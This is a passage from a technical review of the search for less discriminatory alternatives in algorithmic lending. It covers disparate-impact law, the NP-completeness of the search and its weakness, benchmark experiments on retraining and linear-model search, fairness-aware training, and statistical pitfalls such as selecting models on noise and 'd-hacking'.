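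A model that uses the protected attribute only in training can still reproduce any group-specific rule if the other features reveal the group. Lipton and colleagues note that using the attribute this way fits well with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The decision left employers room to consider such effects while designing a test. But Lipton and colleagues argue that a model that reproduces a group-specific rule through other features should be no less suspect in law than one that uses the group openly. Wilms and Heitz raise the same question about algorithms that arrive at group thresholds without anyone intending it.

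Whether group thresholds are lawful affects which frontier a court should use. A lender that selects all high and middle scorers is 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the group-aware limit allows at its level of disparity, yet no rule based on the score alone is better. If group thresholds are unlawful, the plaintiff cannot rely on that difference and has to find an alternative among rules that ignore group membership.

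## Complexity theory: how hard it is to find a lower-disparity classifier

A plaintiff who may use only the three-level score has very little searching to do. With three score levels and no lotteries, there are only eight rules to compare. Each score level adds a fixed amount to a rule's disparity and to its utility:

| Score | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Added to disparity | Added to utility (λ = 1) |
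|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.3% | 26.7% | +0.076 | +0.467 |
| Middle | 28.6% | 33.3% | −0.048 | 0 |
| Low | 37.1% | 40.0% | −0.029 | −0.467 |

Approving everyone at a score level changes disparity by the fraction of group 1 at that level minus the fraction of group 2 at that level. It changes utility by the fraction of all repayers at that level minus λ times the fraction of all defaulters at that level. At λ = 1, a lender that approves only high scorers has a less discriminatory alternative, because also approving the middle scorers lowers disparity without changing utility.

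Laufer and colleagues study the general version, which they call the full-information problem. Applicants fall into types, and the lender knows how common each type is in each group and what share of its members would repay. The problem is to decide whether some deterministic rule has at least as much utility as the lender's current classifier and a smaller absolute disparity. A real lender has to estimate the type frequencies and repayment rates, so its task is at least as hard.

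Every extra type doubles the number of rules. With 300 types, the number of rules has 91 digits, so no computer could check them all. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so even a method that avoids checking every rule would probably be slow on some populations.

### What NP-complete means

A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. The full-information problem is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed rule by adding up the utilities and disparities of the types it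 selects.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods. Basu and Sabin report that the question of whether P equals NP was still open in late November 2026, though most computer scientists believe it does not. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers have regarded as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the 1970s.

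Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem need not take exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves a standard NP-complete problem about n yes-or-no variables in time that grows more slowly than any exponential in n. Such results do not yet help with real searches. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm the same week, and Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

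### Turning a list of integers into loan applicants

The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the integers in a list add up to zero. For the list 2, 3, 4 and −5, the answer is yes, because 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. The problem is easy with four integers but NP-complete in general. Laufer and colleagues show how to turn any list into a population of applicants in which finding a less discriminatory alternative also solves the subset sum problem for that list.

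Each positive integer w becomes a type with 2w people from group 1, and each negative integer becomes a type with 2|w| people from group 2. All of them would repay. The proof then adds one more repayer from group 1 (type E below) and some defaulters (type F), divided so that the two groups end up the same size. The list above can produce these 40 applicants, 20 in each group:

| Type | Integer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Outcome | Added to disparity |
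|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 | Repay | +20 points |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0 | Repay | +30 points |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0 | Repay | +40 points |
| D | −5 | 0 | 10 | Repay | −50 points |
| E | none | 1 | 0 | Repay | +5 points |
| F | none | 1 | 10 | Default | −45 points |

The lender's current classifier approves only the person in type E. Its disparity is 5 points and, at λ = 1, its utility is 1/29, because there are 29 repayers. An alternative needs at least that much utility and a disparity of less than 5 points in either direction. This leaves very few options:

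- It cannot select type F, which contains every defaulter. The false positive rate would be 100%, so utility could not be above zero.
- It cannot select type E. Types A to D change disparity in multiples of 10 points, so adding E's 5 points always leaves a gap of at least 5.
- It must select at least one of types A to D, because selecting nobody has a utility of 0.
- The types it selects must have a total disparity of exactly zero, because any other total is at least 10 points.

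The integers for the selected types therefore add up to zero. In this example, the only less discriminatory alternative is to approve types A, B and D (2 + 3 − 5 = 0), which has a utility of 0.69. If the last integer were −8, no selection from the list would add up to zero, and the lender would have no such alternative.

A computer can carry out the same steps quickly for any list. A fast method for finding less discriminatory alternatives could therefore be used to solve subset sum, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

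The published proof has two small flaws. It states the starting disparity as 1/N, where N is the number of people, but its table implies 2/N, which is the 5 points here. It also calculates utility from shares of the whole population instead of the usual true and false positive rates. With those rates, the step that rules out type F works for λ of 1 or more, but it can fail for a smaller λ because the lender might prefer approving everyone to approving one person. The proof works for any positive λ if we add a large type with the same number of repayers from each group and have the current classifier approve it too.

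### Why the hardness is weak

The problem is hard because the lender must accept or reject whole types. If the lender may use lotteries, it chooses an approval probability for each type, and disparity and utility are both linear in these probabilities. Finding the lowest disparity is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many thousands of variables. In the version of the example with −8, the lender could approve everyone in type D and people in types A, B and C with probability 8/9, which gives zero disparity. In general, there is an optimal rule that uses lotteries for at most two types.

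A lender that wants a deterministic rule can use dynamic programming, which builds up the answer one type at a time:

1. Start with the rule that selects nobody, which has a disparity and utility of 0.
2. Take the next type. For every disparity reached so far, also record the disparity and utility that result from adding this type.
3. If two rules have the same disparity, keep only the one with higher utility. Later types would add the same amounts to both, so the other rule can never catch up.
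4. After the last type, choose the smallest absolute disparity among the rules with enough utility.

For the lender with 600 applicants in group 1 and 400 in group 2, every disparity is a multiple of 1/1,200, so there are at most 2,401 values. With 40 types, the method finds the best of more than a trillion rules in fewer than 100,000 updates.

The method is slow only when the group shares have many digits. If they have k decimal places, there are about 2 × 10ᵏ possible disparities, so each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. Computer scientists call a problem weakly NP-hard when its difficulty depends on the length of the numbers in this way.

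Populations with numbers that long are unrealistic. A list of 40 integers with 12 digits each would produce at least 8 trillion applicants, about a thousand times the world's population. The starting disparity would be less than a trillionth, too small to prompt a lawsuit.

### Two kinds of approximation

Laufer and colleagues argue that a firm can avoid the computational hardness by accepting an approximate answer. They claim that, for any ε above zero, a method taking on the order of n³/ε steps can find an alternative whose disparity is below the current disparity divided by 1 + ε, if one exists. They leave the proof as an exercise.

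If n is the number of types, this claim is false unless P = NP. With ε = 1, an alternative for the 40 applicants would need a disparity below 2.5 points, and the only one available has a disparity of exactly zero. For any other ε, and for the population built from any other list, an alternative must also have a disparity of exactly zero. The approximate method would therefore find an alternative exactly when some of the integers add up to zero, which would solve subset sum. Aiming for a disparity within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum doesn't help either, because that target is zero whenever the minimum is zero.

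If n is the number of people, as in the paper's definitions, the claim is true for any ε up to 1, but the approximation is unnecessary. There are at most n types and roughly n²/2 possible disparities, so dynamic programming finds the exact answer in about n³/2 steps.

A different guarantee does hold when n is the number of types. To get within a fixed amount ε (such as one percentage point) of the lowest possible disparity, the lender can round each type's disparity to the nearest multiple of ε/n and then run the dynamic program without rounding the utilities. Rounding changes each type's disparity by at most ε/(2n), so it changes a whole rule's disparity by at most ε/2.

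The program then picks the rule with the lowest rounded disparity. Rounding may have lowered this rule's disparity by up to ε/2 and raised the best rule's by up to ε/2, so the chosen rule's true disparity is at most ε above the minimum. The chosen rule always meets the utility requirement.

This takes about 2n²/ε steps. With 300 types and ε = 0.01, that is 18 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. If the method's best rule has a disparity of 6 points, no rule based on the same types and with enough utility can have a disparity below 5 points.

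This supports Laufer and colleagues' practical conclusion, although their formal claim does not. They suggest that an alternative should have to improve on the firm's classifier by more than a trivial amount. If that amount is fixed in percentage points, a firm that knows the probabilities can search thoroughly enough to be safe from challenge.

### The simulation

Laufer and colleagues tested an exact algorithm and three approximate ones, each with a different ε, on 250 randomly generated instances of the problem. Of these, 164 had a less discriminatory alternative and 86 did not. (The appendix text gives the total as 202, but 164 and 86 add up to 250.) Each instance had four or five types, group shares with up to four decimal places and probabilities of a positive outcome with up to two.

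The exact algorithm's worst running times rose steeply as the number of digits increased. The approximate algorithms found an alternative in a high proportion of the cases that had one. But five types allow only 32 rules, and a computer could try them all almost instantly, however many digits the numbers had. The simulation therefore shows that one exact algorithm slows down, not that these instances are hard. The approximate algorithms' success also doesn't prove the formal claim, because random populations are unlikely to resemble the ones built from difficult lists of integers.

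### The defence that a search is too burdensome

Firms are likely to argue in court that finding an alternative is computationally intractable, according to *The Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a workshop paper. The theorem gives this argument little support because it concerns finding the exact minimum in the worst case, while a plaintiff needs only a significantly better rule. In the first version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues write that a firm that missed an alternative is more likely to have lacked information, or failed to collect it, than to have been stopped by computational difficulty.

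The theorem is arguably more of a problem for a firm trying to prove that no alternative exists. A court can check a plaintiff's proposed rule by simple addition, but no known method can quickly check, for every population, that nothing better exists. The firm would have to settle for showing that any further improvement must be small.

These arguments assume that the lender knows the true probabilities. Laufer and colleagues stress that their results do not show that a firm can efficiently learn a nearly least discriminatory model from data, but they cite other research that does this for several kinds of model. For example, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) find the least discriminatory linear model for a lending task in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives*.

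Learning from data can be hard for reasons unrelated to long numbers. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) proves that no fast algorithm can always do about as well as the best non-discriminatory linear predictor, assuming that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard. This is again a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how hard a particular lender's search would be.

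The law is unclear about how much effort a firm must make to find a lower-disparity classifier. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) finds that courts do not expect firms to bear significant costs, but do not let them dismiss an alternative just because it costs something. HUD's guidance stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some increase in cost would not be enough to justify rejecting an alternative.

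Critics also object that a search could go on forever, because one more model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule, under which a firm keeps training new models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is worth the cost of training another. In their tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. A firm that can afford to train one such model can probably afford to train 60, unless the model is very large.

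The search may be much harder for plaintiffs, who often lack the computing power and data to train a comparable model. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that plaintiffs in employment cases have to prove that the employer could have found an alternative without "undue hardship". They propose training as few as seven small models and using a formula to estimate from them the frontier for a model as large as the disputed one. The plaintiff would still need a small sample of the training data from the employer or developer, along with estimates of the model's size and the amount of its training data. So far, they have tested the method only on synthetic data.

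## Experiments on benchmark datasets

The proofs so far assume that outcomes or true probabilities are known. A developer knows neither for new cases, and must train a model on past cases and hope that its disparity stays low on new ones. Researchers usually study this problem on a few public datasets, and Laufer and colleagues use two of the best known. Adult contains census income records from 1994 for 32,561 Americans. German Credit labels 1,000 people in Germany as good or bad credit risks. In both datasets, the groups are men and women.

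### The ceilings for the two datasets

| | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Men (positives) | 21,790 (6,662) | 690 (499) |
| Women (positives) | 10,771 (1,179) | 310 (201) |
| Base rate, men | 30.6% | 72.3% |
| Base rate, women | 10.9% | 64.8% |
| Accuracy ceiling with equal selection rates | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| Utility ceiling at λ = 1 | 0.914 | 0.926 |

The accuracy ceilings follow from the share of women in each dataset and the gap in base rates. To equalise selection rates on Adult, an otherwise perfect classifier would have to select 2,114 women with incomes of $50,000 or less. On German Credit, it would have to accept 23 women who are bad risks.

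The accuracy ceiling does not bind on either dataset, because real models make far more errors than it requires. Good models classify about 87% of Adult cases correctly, which leaves about 4,200 errors, twice the number the ceiling requires. On German Credit, they seldom reach 80% accuracy, while approving every applicant gives 70%.

Newer models predict somewhat better. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, ranked borrowers by their risk of default better than CatBoost, a leading conventional method, on 13 of 14 datasets. But a model would have to halve the usual error rate on Adult before the ceiling constrained it.

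### Retraining the same model 10,000 times

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search in which they trained the same kind of model many times and kept the version with the lowest disparity. They split each dataset into training, evaluation and test sets, and trained 10,000 versions of each model. Most versions used a new random sample of the training data, in which some people appear several times and others not at all. For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, they also tried keeping the data fixed and changing only the random seed.

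To imitate a firm with a limited budget, they sampled up to 100 of these models, picked the one with the lowest disparity on the evaluation data, and measured that model on the test data. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the sampled models. An asterisk means the change went in the same direction in at least 95% of the repeats.

| Dataset | Model | What varies | Change in disparity | Change in utility | Search picks the best model |
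|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | Sample | −0.045* | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult | Logistic regression | Sample | −0.017* | −0.019* | 64% |
| Adult | Random forest | Seed | −0.006* | +0.013* | 30% |
| Adult | Random forest | Sample | −0.010* | +0.012* | 37% |
| German Credit | Decision tree | Sample | −0.002 | −0.001 | 1.1% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | Sample | −0.014 | −0.006 | 1.8% |
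| German Credit | Random forest | Seed | +0.002 | −0.003 | 0.4% |
| German Credit | Random forest | Sample | −0.006 | +0.003 | 1.3% |

On Adult, the random forests with lower disparity also tended to have higher utility. This is the most encouraging result, because the random forest started with the highest utility and the highest disparity of the three models. For logistic regression, utility fell more than disparity, and the resulting model would fail a strict test for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA).

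None of the changes on German Credit is significant. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and an already tiny starting disparity. The last column supports their explanation. It shows how often the chosen model also had the lowest disparity on the test data, which was barely more than the 1% expected from picking one of the 100 models at random.

The 2,000 repeats all use the same 10,000 models and test data. They show that the Adult results do not depend on which 100 models a firm trains, but they do not show that the results would hold for different people.

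Even on Adult, the search among random forests usually did not select the model that turned out to have the lowest disparity. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often have tested and rejected a less discriminatory model. Some legal scholars have suggested holding such rejections against firms, but Laufer and colleagues advise against it.

### Why retraining reaches so little of the polygon

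An oracle with 87% accuracy on the Adult dataset could have any selection-rate disparity from about −20 to +45 percentage points. Retraining changed disparity by 0.6 to 4.5 points. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that retraining searches only a "narrow slice" of the possible classifiers.

Much of the polygon is unreachable for any model that has to predict from features. On Adult, these models had only four features: marital status, weekly working hours, education and type of employer.

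The retrained models also agree about most people, because each new sample contains about 63% of the people in the training data and training always optimizes for predictive accuracy. A random forest averages over many trees, which cancels much of the variation from a new seed. A single decision tree is less stable, which probably explains why it gave the search more varied models to choose from.

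The models are not trained to have low disparity, so finding one that does depends on chance. If the disparities of the retrained models follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 10,000 about 3.9. Training a hundred times as many models therefore lowers the minimum by only about 1.4 standard deviations. Hays and colleagues use such diminishing returns to decide when a firm may stop searching.

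Some lenders vary more than the random seed. A few of the practitioners in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) described building thousands of candidate models with different design choices, then selecting the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. The tolerance also makes a fairer model easier to find, because the lender can accept slightly lower performance.

### Searching every linear model at once

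Gillis and colleagues search all linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and approve an applicant if the total is high enough.

The method is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each applicant has a variable that equals 1 if the classifier decides wrongly and 0 otherwise. The solver searches for the weights that give the lowest disparity without rejecting more repayers, or approving more defaulters, than the original model does. It also calculates a lower bound on the disparity of any linear classifier that meets these conditions. If the best model found reaches that bound, no linear classifier that meets the conditions can have a lower disparity on those applicants.

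The experiments measure disparity as the gap between groups in false negative rate, the share of repayers whom the lender rejects. The method can also minimise the gap in selection rates, but the published results use false negative rates, so they do not translate directly into positions in the polygon.

Gillis and colleagues used Adult, German Credit and a FICO dataset of 10,459 credit applicants. For FICO, they compared people with and without a thin credit file, which is not a protected characteristic but can be a proxy for one. They trained a logistic regression or a random forest on 60% of each dataset, searched for an alternative classifier on another 20% and tested it on the rest. They did this for a standard lender, a stricter lender and a population with fewer people who repay, for a total of 18 searches. They gave the solver up to an hour per search, and it proved its answer optimal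 in 14 of them.

The table gives the gap in false negative rates for the standard lender, before and after the search.

| Dataset | Original model | Gap on search data | Gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | Logistic regression | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% |
| FICO | Random forest | 1.4% → 0.0% | 4.1% → 3.9% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% |
| German Credit | Random forest | 10.1% → 0.0% | 8.2% → 1.7% |
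| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% |
| Adult | Random forest | 0.7% → 0.0% | 2.9% → 1.8% |

The search reduced the gap in all 18 cases on the data it used, and in 15 of them on the test data. Gillis and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains generalise, which they attribute to the simplicity of linear models.

On the test data, only two of the 18 alternatives kept both error rates at or below those of the original model. A third qualifies under the paper's half-point tolerance for random forests. All three were on the Adult dataset, and they reduced the gap by about one percentage point or less.

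On the German Credit dataset, the reported percentages fit a test set of 139 good risks and 61 bad ones. The original logistic regression approved 80 of the good risks and 21 of the bad ones, while the alternative approved 110 and 38. The alternative was fairer and raised accuracy from 60% to 66.5%, but it was less profitable under the paper's assumption that a lender needs three good loans to make up for one default. On that assumption, the original model's approvals would have earned the equivalent of 17 good loans, and the alternative's would have lost the equivalent of four.

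The cause is probably overfitting. The solver searched for weights on 56 features using data from only about 200 people. The weights it found rejected none of the good risks in that group but 21% of those in the test data. With so little search data, a proof that a linear model is optimal on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on new applicants. The proof also doesn't rule out that a non-linear model, or one with other features, would do better, as Gillis and colleagues point out.

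### Comparing model families on mortgage data

A firm can also try other types of model. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) call this a "horizontal" search, as opposed to a "vertical" search within one type, and recommend it as a first step for organisations with few resources.

They compared five model families on US mortgage applications from 2021, which lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The models predicted whether the lender had denied each application. The table gives the absolute differences between white and Black applicants in two error rates. A false positive is a predicted denial for an application that the lender approved.

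| Model | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 points | 10 points |
| K-nearest neighbours | 5 points | 4 points |
| Decision tree | 11 points | 17 points |
| Naive Bayes | 14 points | 5 points |
| Random forest | 24 points | 43 points |

The random forest had the highest median accuracy, just over 67%, and by far the largest gaps. Logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies each applicant the same way as the most similar past cases, also had relatively high accuracy and much smaller gaps. A lender willing to give up a little accuracy could reduce the gaps a lot by using either of these instead of the random forest. The study does not tabulate the gap in selection rates, so the five models cannot be placed in the polygon.

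Samad and colleagues also simulated a lender with $1 billion to lend that approves applicants in order of their predicted chance of repaying. The random forest without race as an input produced the highest expected loan value but led to more denials of Black applicants. Naive Bayes with race as an input led to the fewest. Adding race generally lowered denial rates for Black applicants, but it would expose a lender to a claim of disparate treatment.

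The weakest part of the study is its outcome variable. The data do not record whether anyone repaid, so the simulation assumes that every approved applicant would repay and every denied applicant would default. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with the decisions of past lenders, who may have discriminated.

### Training for lower disparity

Ordinary training did not aim for low disparity in any of these models. Developers can add that goal, for example by penalising a gap in selection rates during training. Samad and colleagues report that they had earlier trained mortgage models to make the groups' distributions more alike, which cut racial disparities in approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy.

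When a model is trained to limit disparity, the developer usually has to fix the balance between accuracy and disparity in advance and retrain the model to change it. A firm can move group thresholds at any time, but they can only use the scores that the model already produces. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) combine the two approaches in a method called Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB).

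If a firm that has set thresholds to equalise selection rates decides to tolerate some disparity, the thresholds move back towards 1/2, and decisions change for people whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. The gain in accuracy is largest for those whose probability of a positive outcome is furthest from 1/2. If many people are just beside the zero-disparity threshold, even a small relaxation recovers a lot of accuracy. GFB trains a network to move scores towards that threshold, while another part of the training objective keeps the predictions accurate. This second part is essential because recovering accuracy quickly is of no use if the model is too inaccurate at zero disparity.

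Sakata and Fukuchi compared GFB with four other methods. FairBayes trains an ordinary model and then applies a separate threshold to each group. EPO and FairBiNN train for lower disparity and need a separate model for each balance between accuracy and disparity, while YOTO trains one network that takes the desired balance as an input. The datasets were Adult, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and two collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. The task was to predict whether people had labelled the face attractive in CelebA, and whether the person was at least 30 in UTKFace.

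Each method was run at ten settings, and the resulting curve was scored by its hypervolume. This is the area made up of all pairs of accuracy and disparity that are worse on both measures than some point on the curve, so a larger hypervolume is better.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFB | 0.801 | 0.816 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| FairBayes | 0.785 | 0.760 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
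| FairBiNN | 0.755 | 0.841 | 0.692 | 0.888 |
| EPO | 0.724 | 0.819 | 0.773 | 0.846 |
| YOTO | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.607 | 0.748 |

GFB's average result was better than FairBayes's on every dataset, though on Adult the difference of 0.016 is smaller than the variation between the five runs. FairBiNN did better on COMPAS and UTKFace. It also produced a larger number of poor results at some settings, which affects a second measure in the paper but not the hypervolume.

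GFB's practical advantage is speed. On Adult, it took 107 seconds to train and FairBayes took 75, and both could then switch to a new disparity limit in about 0.02 seconds. EPO and FairBiNN needed over 100 seconds of training for every new setting.

Sakata and Fukuchi scale these scores to the best and worst results among the methods they compared, so the scores don't measure the distance to the polygon's edge, and 0.80 does not mean 80% of what is possible. GFB also uses a separate scoring function and threshold for each group, which exposes a lender to the same legal objection as any other group-aware rule.

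Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, describe FairTFM, a method that does not need the group of the person being classified. Like TabPFN, it is a pretrained network that predicts outcomes in a new table from labelled examples, without further training. During pretraining on artificial tables, they repeatedly picked one column as the protected attribute. They trained one part of the network to predict that column and the rest to make this prediction harder. A bank could then mark sex as the protected attribute in its past cases, and the network is meant to ignore sex and anything that reveals it.

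The tests of FairTFM covered 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, which combined five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states, and 12 tasks from other datasets. Averaged over the 120 survey tasks, the most accurate models were TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, two pretrained networks with no fairness training, but they were also among the most unequal. Compared with the strongest of these networks, FairTFM improved the fairness measures, which include the gap in selection rates, by 32–75% but was 2–11% less accurate.

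### How the data and the starting model shape the result

The Adult dataset is more than 30 years old and does not record applications for anything, but it remains a standard test. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) uses it alongside three other common datasets, one of which has only 303 people. The survey data in the FairTFM tests are newer and far more varied, but they also cover matters such as income, employment and travel time to work rather than decisions about applicants. All 120 tasks come from a single survey, so their results are not independent of one another.

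Experiments on the same dataset can differ so much in set-up that their results are hard to compare. Laufer and colleagues used four features of the Adult dataset and weighted the training so that the few high earners together counted as much as everyone else. Gillis and colleagues used 30 yes-or-no features and a strict threshold. Their standard logistic regression missed 84% of the high earners in the test data, so it selected only about 5% of people. At that rate, the gap between men and women could not exceed about seven points, even if everyone selected were a man. The network that Zhao and Gordon trained on Adult had a gap of 19 points. Both figures depend on the set-up, and a developer could move between them largely by changing the threshold.

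The choice of features is just as arbitrary. Marital status, one of the four features that Laufer and colleagues kept, may help to predict income and may also differ between men and women. Leaving it out could change both the best accuracy and the disparity at that accuracy, but a search that holds the features fixed cannot measure that change. All these searches also hold the prediction target fixed, so they exclude models that predict repayment instead of past approval.

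The model a firm starts with matters most for the legal question. A search cannot remove more disparity than the original model has, which is one reason why Laufer and colleagues found so little to remove on German Credit. The original model also sets the accuracy an alternative has to match. At some settings, FairTFM is fairer than logistic regression and often more accurate, so it could be a less discriminatory alternative for a lender that still uses logistic regression. A lender that already uses TabPFNv2.5 would lose accuracy by switching to FairTFM.

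## Statistical inference: what a finite sample can show

A lender can measure accuracy only on people whose outcomes it knows, but it can measure disparity on everyone who applies. Laufer and colleagues show that a legal standard would be far too easy to meet if it measured an alternative decision rule's accuracy on the data used to build the lender's model, and the alternative's disparity on people who have applied since. Their first proposition is that if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule has perfect accuracy on one dataset and zero disparity on another.

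The rule approves everyone in the first dataset who repaid, rejects everyone in it who defaulted, and approves everyone in the second dataset. Such a rule is possible because no two applicants are identical, so each can be identified by their exact recorded details. The rule captures no general pattern in who repays, so a lender can't sensibly use it to decide about new applicants.

No court would accept this rule as an alternative, but it is hard to define "alternative" in a way that excludes it and still allows ordinary models. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most similar past applicant, is also perfectly accurate on its own training data, as is a sufficiently flexible neural network. Someone who already knows the outcomes can almost always construct a better classifier on the recorded data, so the existence of one proves very little.

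### Projected performance

Developers usually check for this problem by testing the model on data held back from training. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no held-out data for judging a plaintiff's proposal, since the plaintiff may have used every available record to find it. New applicants would provide a fresh test of disparity, but their repayments could take years to observe.

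This is why Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory alternative by how well a court can reasonably expect it to perform on people neither side has seen. They judge what is reasonable mainly by the model's complexity. Suppose a firm uses a logistic regression because it has little data, and a plaintiff proposes a complex neural network that does better on every recorded measure. The court should still doubt the network, because complex models can fit the peculiarities of a small dataset. If both models come from the same class, such as decision trees of the same depth, the court can usually compare their measured results directly. Comparisons between classes need case-by-case judgement, and complexity is not always a reliable guide. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge recent research in which very large models generalise well.

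A court must also choose which data to use for the projection. Suppose a firm finds two models that look equally good before deployment and picks one arbitrarily. Data from later applicants then suggest that the other would have had less disparity. If the court includes these data, the plaintiff can present the rejected model as an alternative, although the firm couldn't tell the two apart when it chose. Laufer and colleagues conclude that data from before deployment are better for deciding whether the firm did something wrong, while a court that wants to improve future decisions should use all the data. They leave the conflict between these two aims unresolved.

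### Selecting on noise

Held-out data give an unbiased estimate of a single model's disparity, but the estimate is biased downward if the model was chosen because its estimate was the lowest of many. Suppose a firm trains 100 models. Their true disparities vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent random error of the same size. The lowest measured disparity will be about 7 points below the average. On average, only half of that difference is real, because choosing the lowest measurement favors models with negative errors as well as models with low true disparity.

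Errors of this size are realistic. If the lender with 1,000 applicants measured its 30-point disparity on a new sample of 600 people from one group and 400 from the other, the standard error would be about 3 points. Comparisons between models are more precise when the models are tested on the same people, because they share much of their sampling error. But if two models disagree about 10% of each group, the difference between their disparities still has a standard error of about 2 points.

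The firm can remove the bias by measuring the chosen model again on data not used to choose it. In the searches by Gillis and colleagues, five of the six alternatives for the standard lender had no gap in false negative rates on the search data but had gaps of 1.7 to 4.7 points on the test data.

Fresh data correct the estimate for the chosen model, but the firm may still have chosen the wrong one. In the retraining experiment by Laufer and colleagues, this became more likely as the firm compared more models. So even if the firm searched in good faith, a plaintiff who tests all the discarded models on newer data will often find one that looks better than the firm's choice.

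A firm can also exploit noise deliberately. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn in *D-Hacking* that if firms only have to report fairness on their training data, they can pick a model whose low disparity will not last. According to an earlier project description (Data Science Institute, 2022), they planned to search a large family of models with good overall performance, pick the one with the best measured fairness, and test it on held-out or similar data. They hoped to show that it could do worse there than other models, in which case the search would have increased discrimination. The finished paper demonstrates d-hacking and recommends ways to prevent it.

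Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) show that even for a single model, changing the evaluation method can produce large differences in a fairness measure. A requirement to report disparity therefore has to specify the test data and evaluation method in advance, or firms can choose the most favorable ones.

### A test for whether an algorithm can be improved

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, keep the search for an alternative separate from the test of it. Their null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm is both fairer than the current one and more accurate for each group. An analyst tests it as follows:

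1. Split the data at random, for example into two halves.
2. Use the first half to find a promising alternative, by any suitable search method.
3. Use the second half to test whether the alternative is more accurate for group 1, more accurate for group 2 and less disparate. All three improvements must be statistically significant.
4. Repeat these steps with new random splits and take the median p-value. (A p-value is the probability of seeing results at least this favourable if the null hypothesis were true.)
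5. Reject the null hypothesis if the median is below half the usual threshold, which means 2.5% for a test at the 5% level.

In the third step, the analyst uses the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the test data to see how much each measured improvement varies by chance. This works for many definitions of accuracy and fairness. The analyst can also restrict the permitted algorithms, for example to those that select a fixed number of people.

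The lower threshold corrects for taking the median p-value across splits. If the null hypothesis is true, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of giving a p-value below 2.5%. The median can be that low only if at least half of the splits give such a value, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

Repeating the split also makes cheating harder, because an analyst who needed only one split could try many and report the most favourable result. Auerbach and colleagues model this as a game in which the analyst repeats the whole procedure and reports a single p-value. They prove that combining several splits lowers the chance of a false rejection. They still assume that the analyst has not designed the search around the test data, which is hard to verify if the analyst had all the data from the start.

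Requiring accuracy to improve in both groups is stricter than the usual legal definition. The lender in the earlier example could halve its disparity by moving 36 approvals from group 1 to group 2. Overall accuracy would stay at 80%, but accuracy within group 1 would fall to 79.3% while accuracy within group 2 would rise to 81%, so the alternative would fail this test. Auerbach and colleagues say the method extends easily to a single measure of overall accuracy.

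Even then, 1,000 applicants would be too few to show that accuracy had not fallen. The lender's alternative changes 72 decisions, half for the better and half for the worse. The change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.85 points, so the data could not rule out a true loss of 1.4 points. The drop in disparity is much easier to establish, because it is 15 points with a standard error of 1.7. To rule out a half-point loss of accuracy with 95% confidence, the lender would need about 7,800 applicants. A court that demands proof of no loss would therefore reject many good alternatives. The test can allow for a small loss, because the analyst chooses how much accuracy must change in each group.

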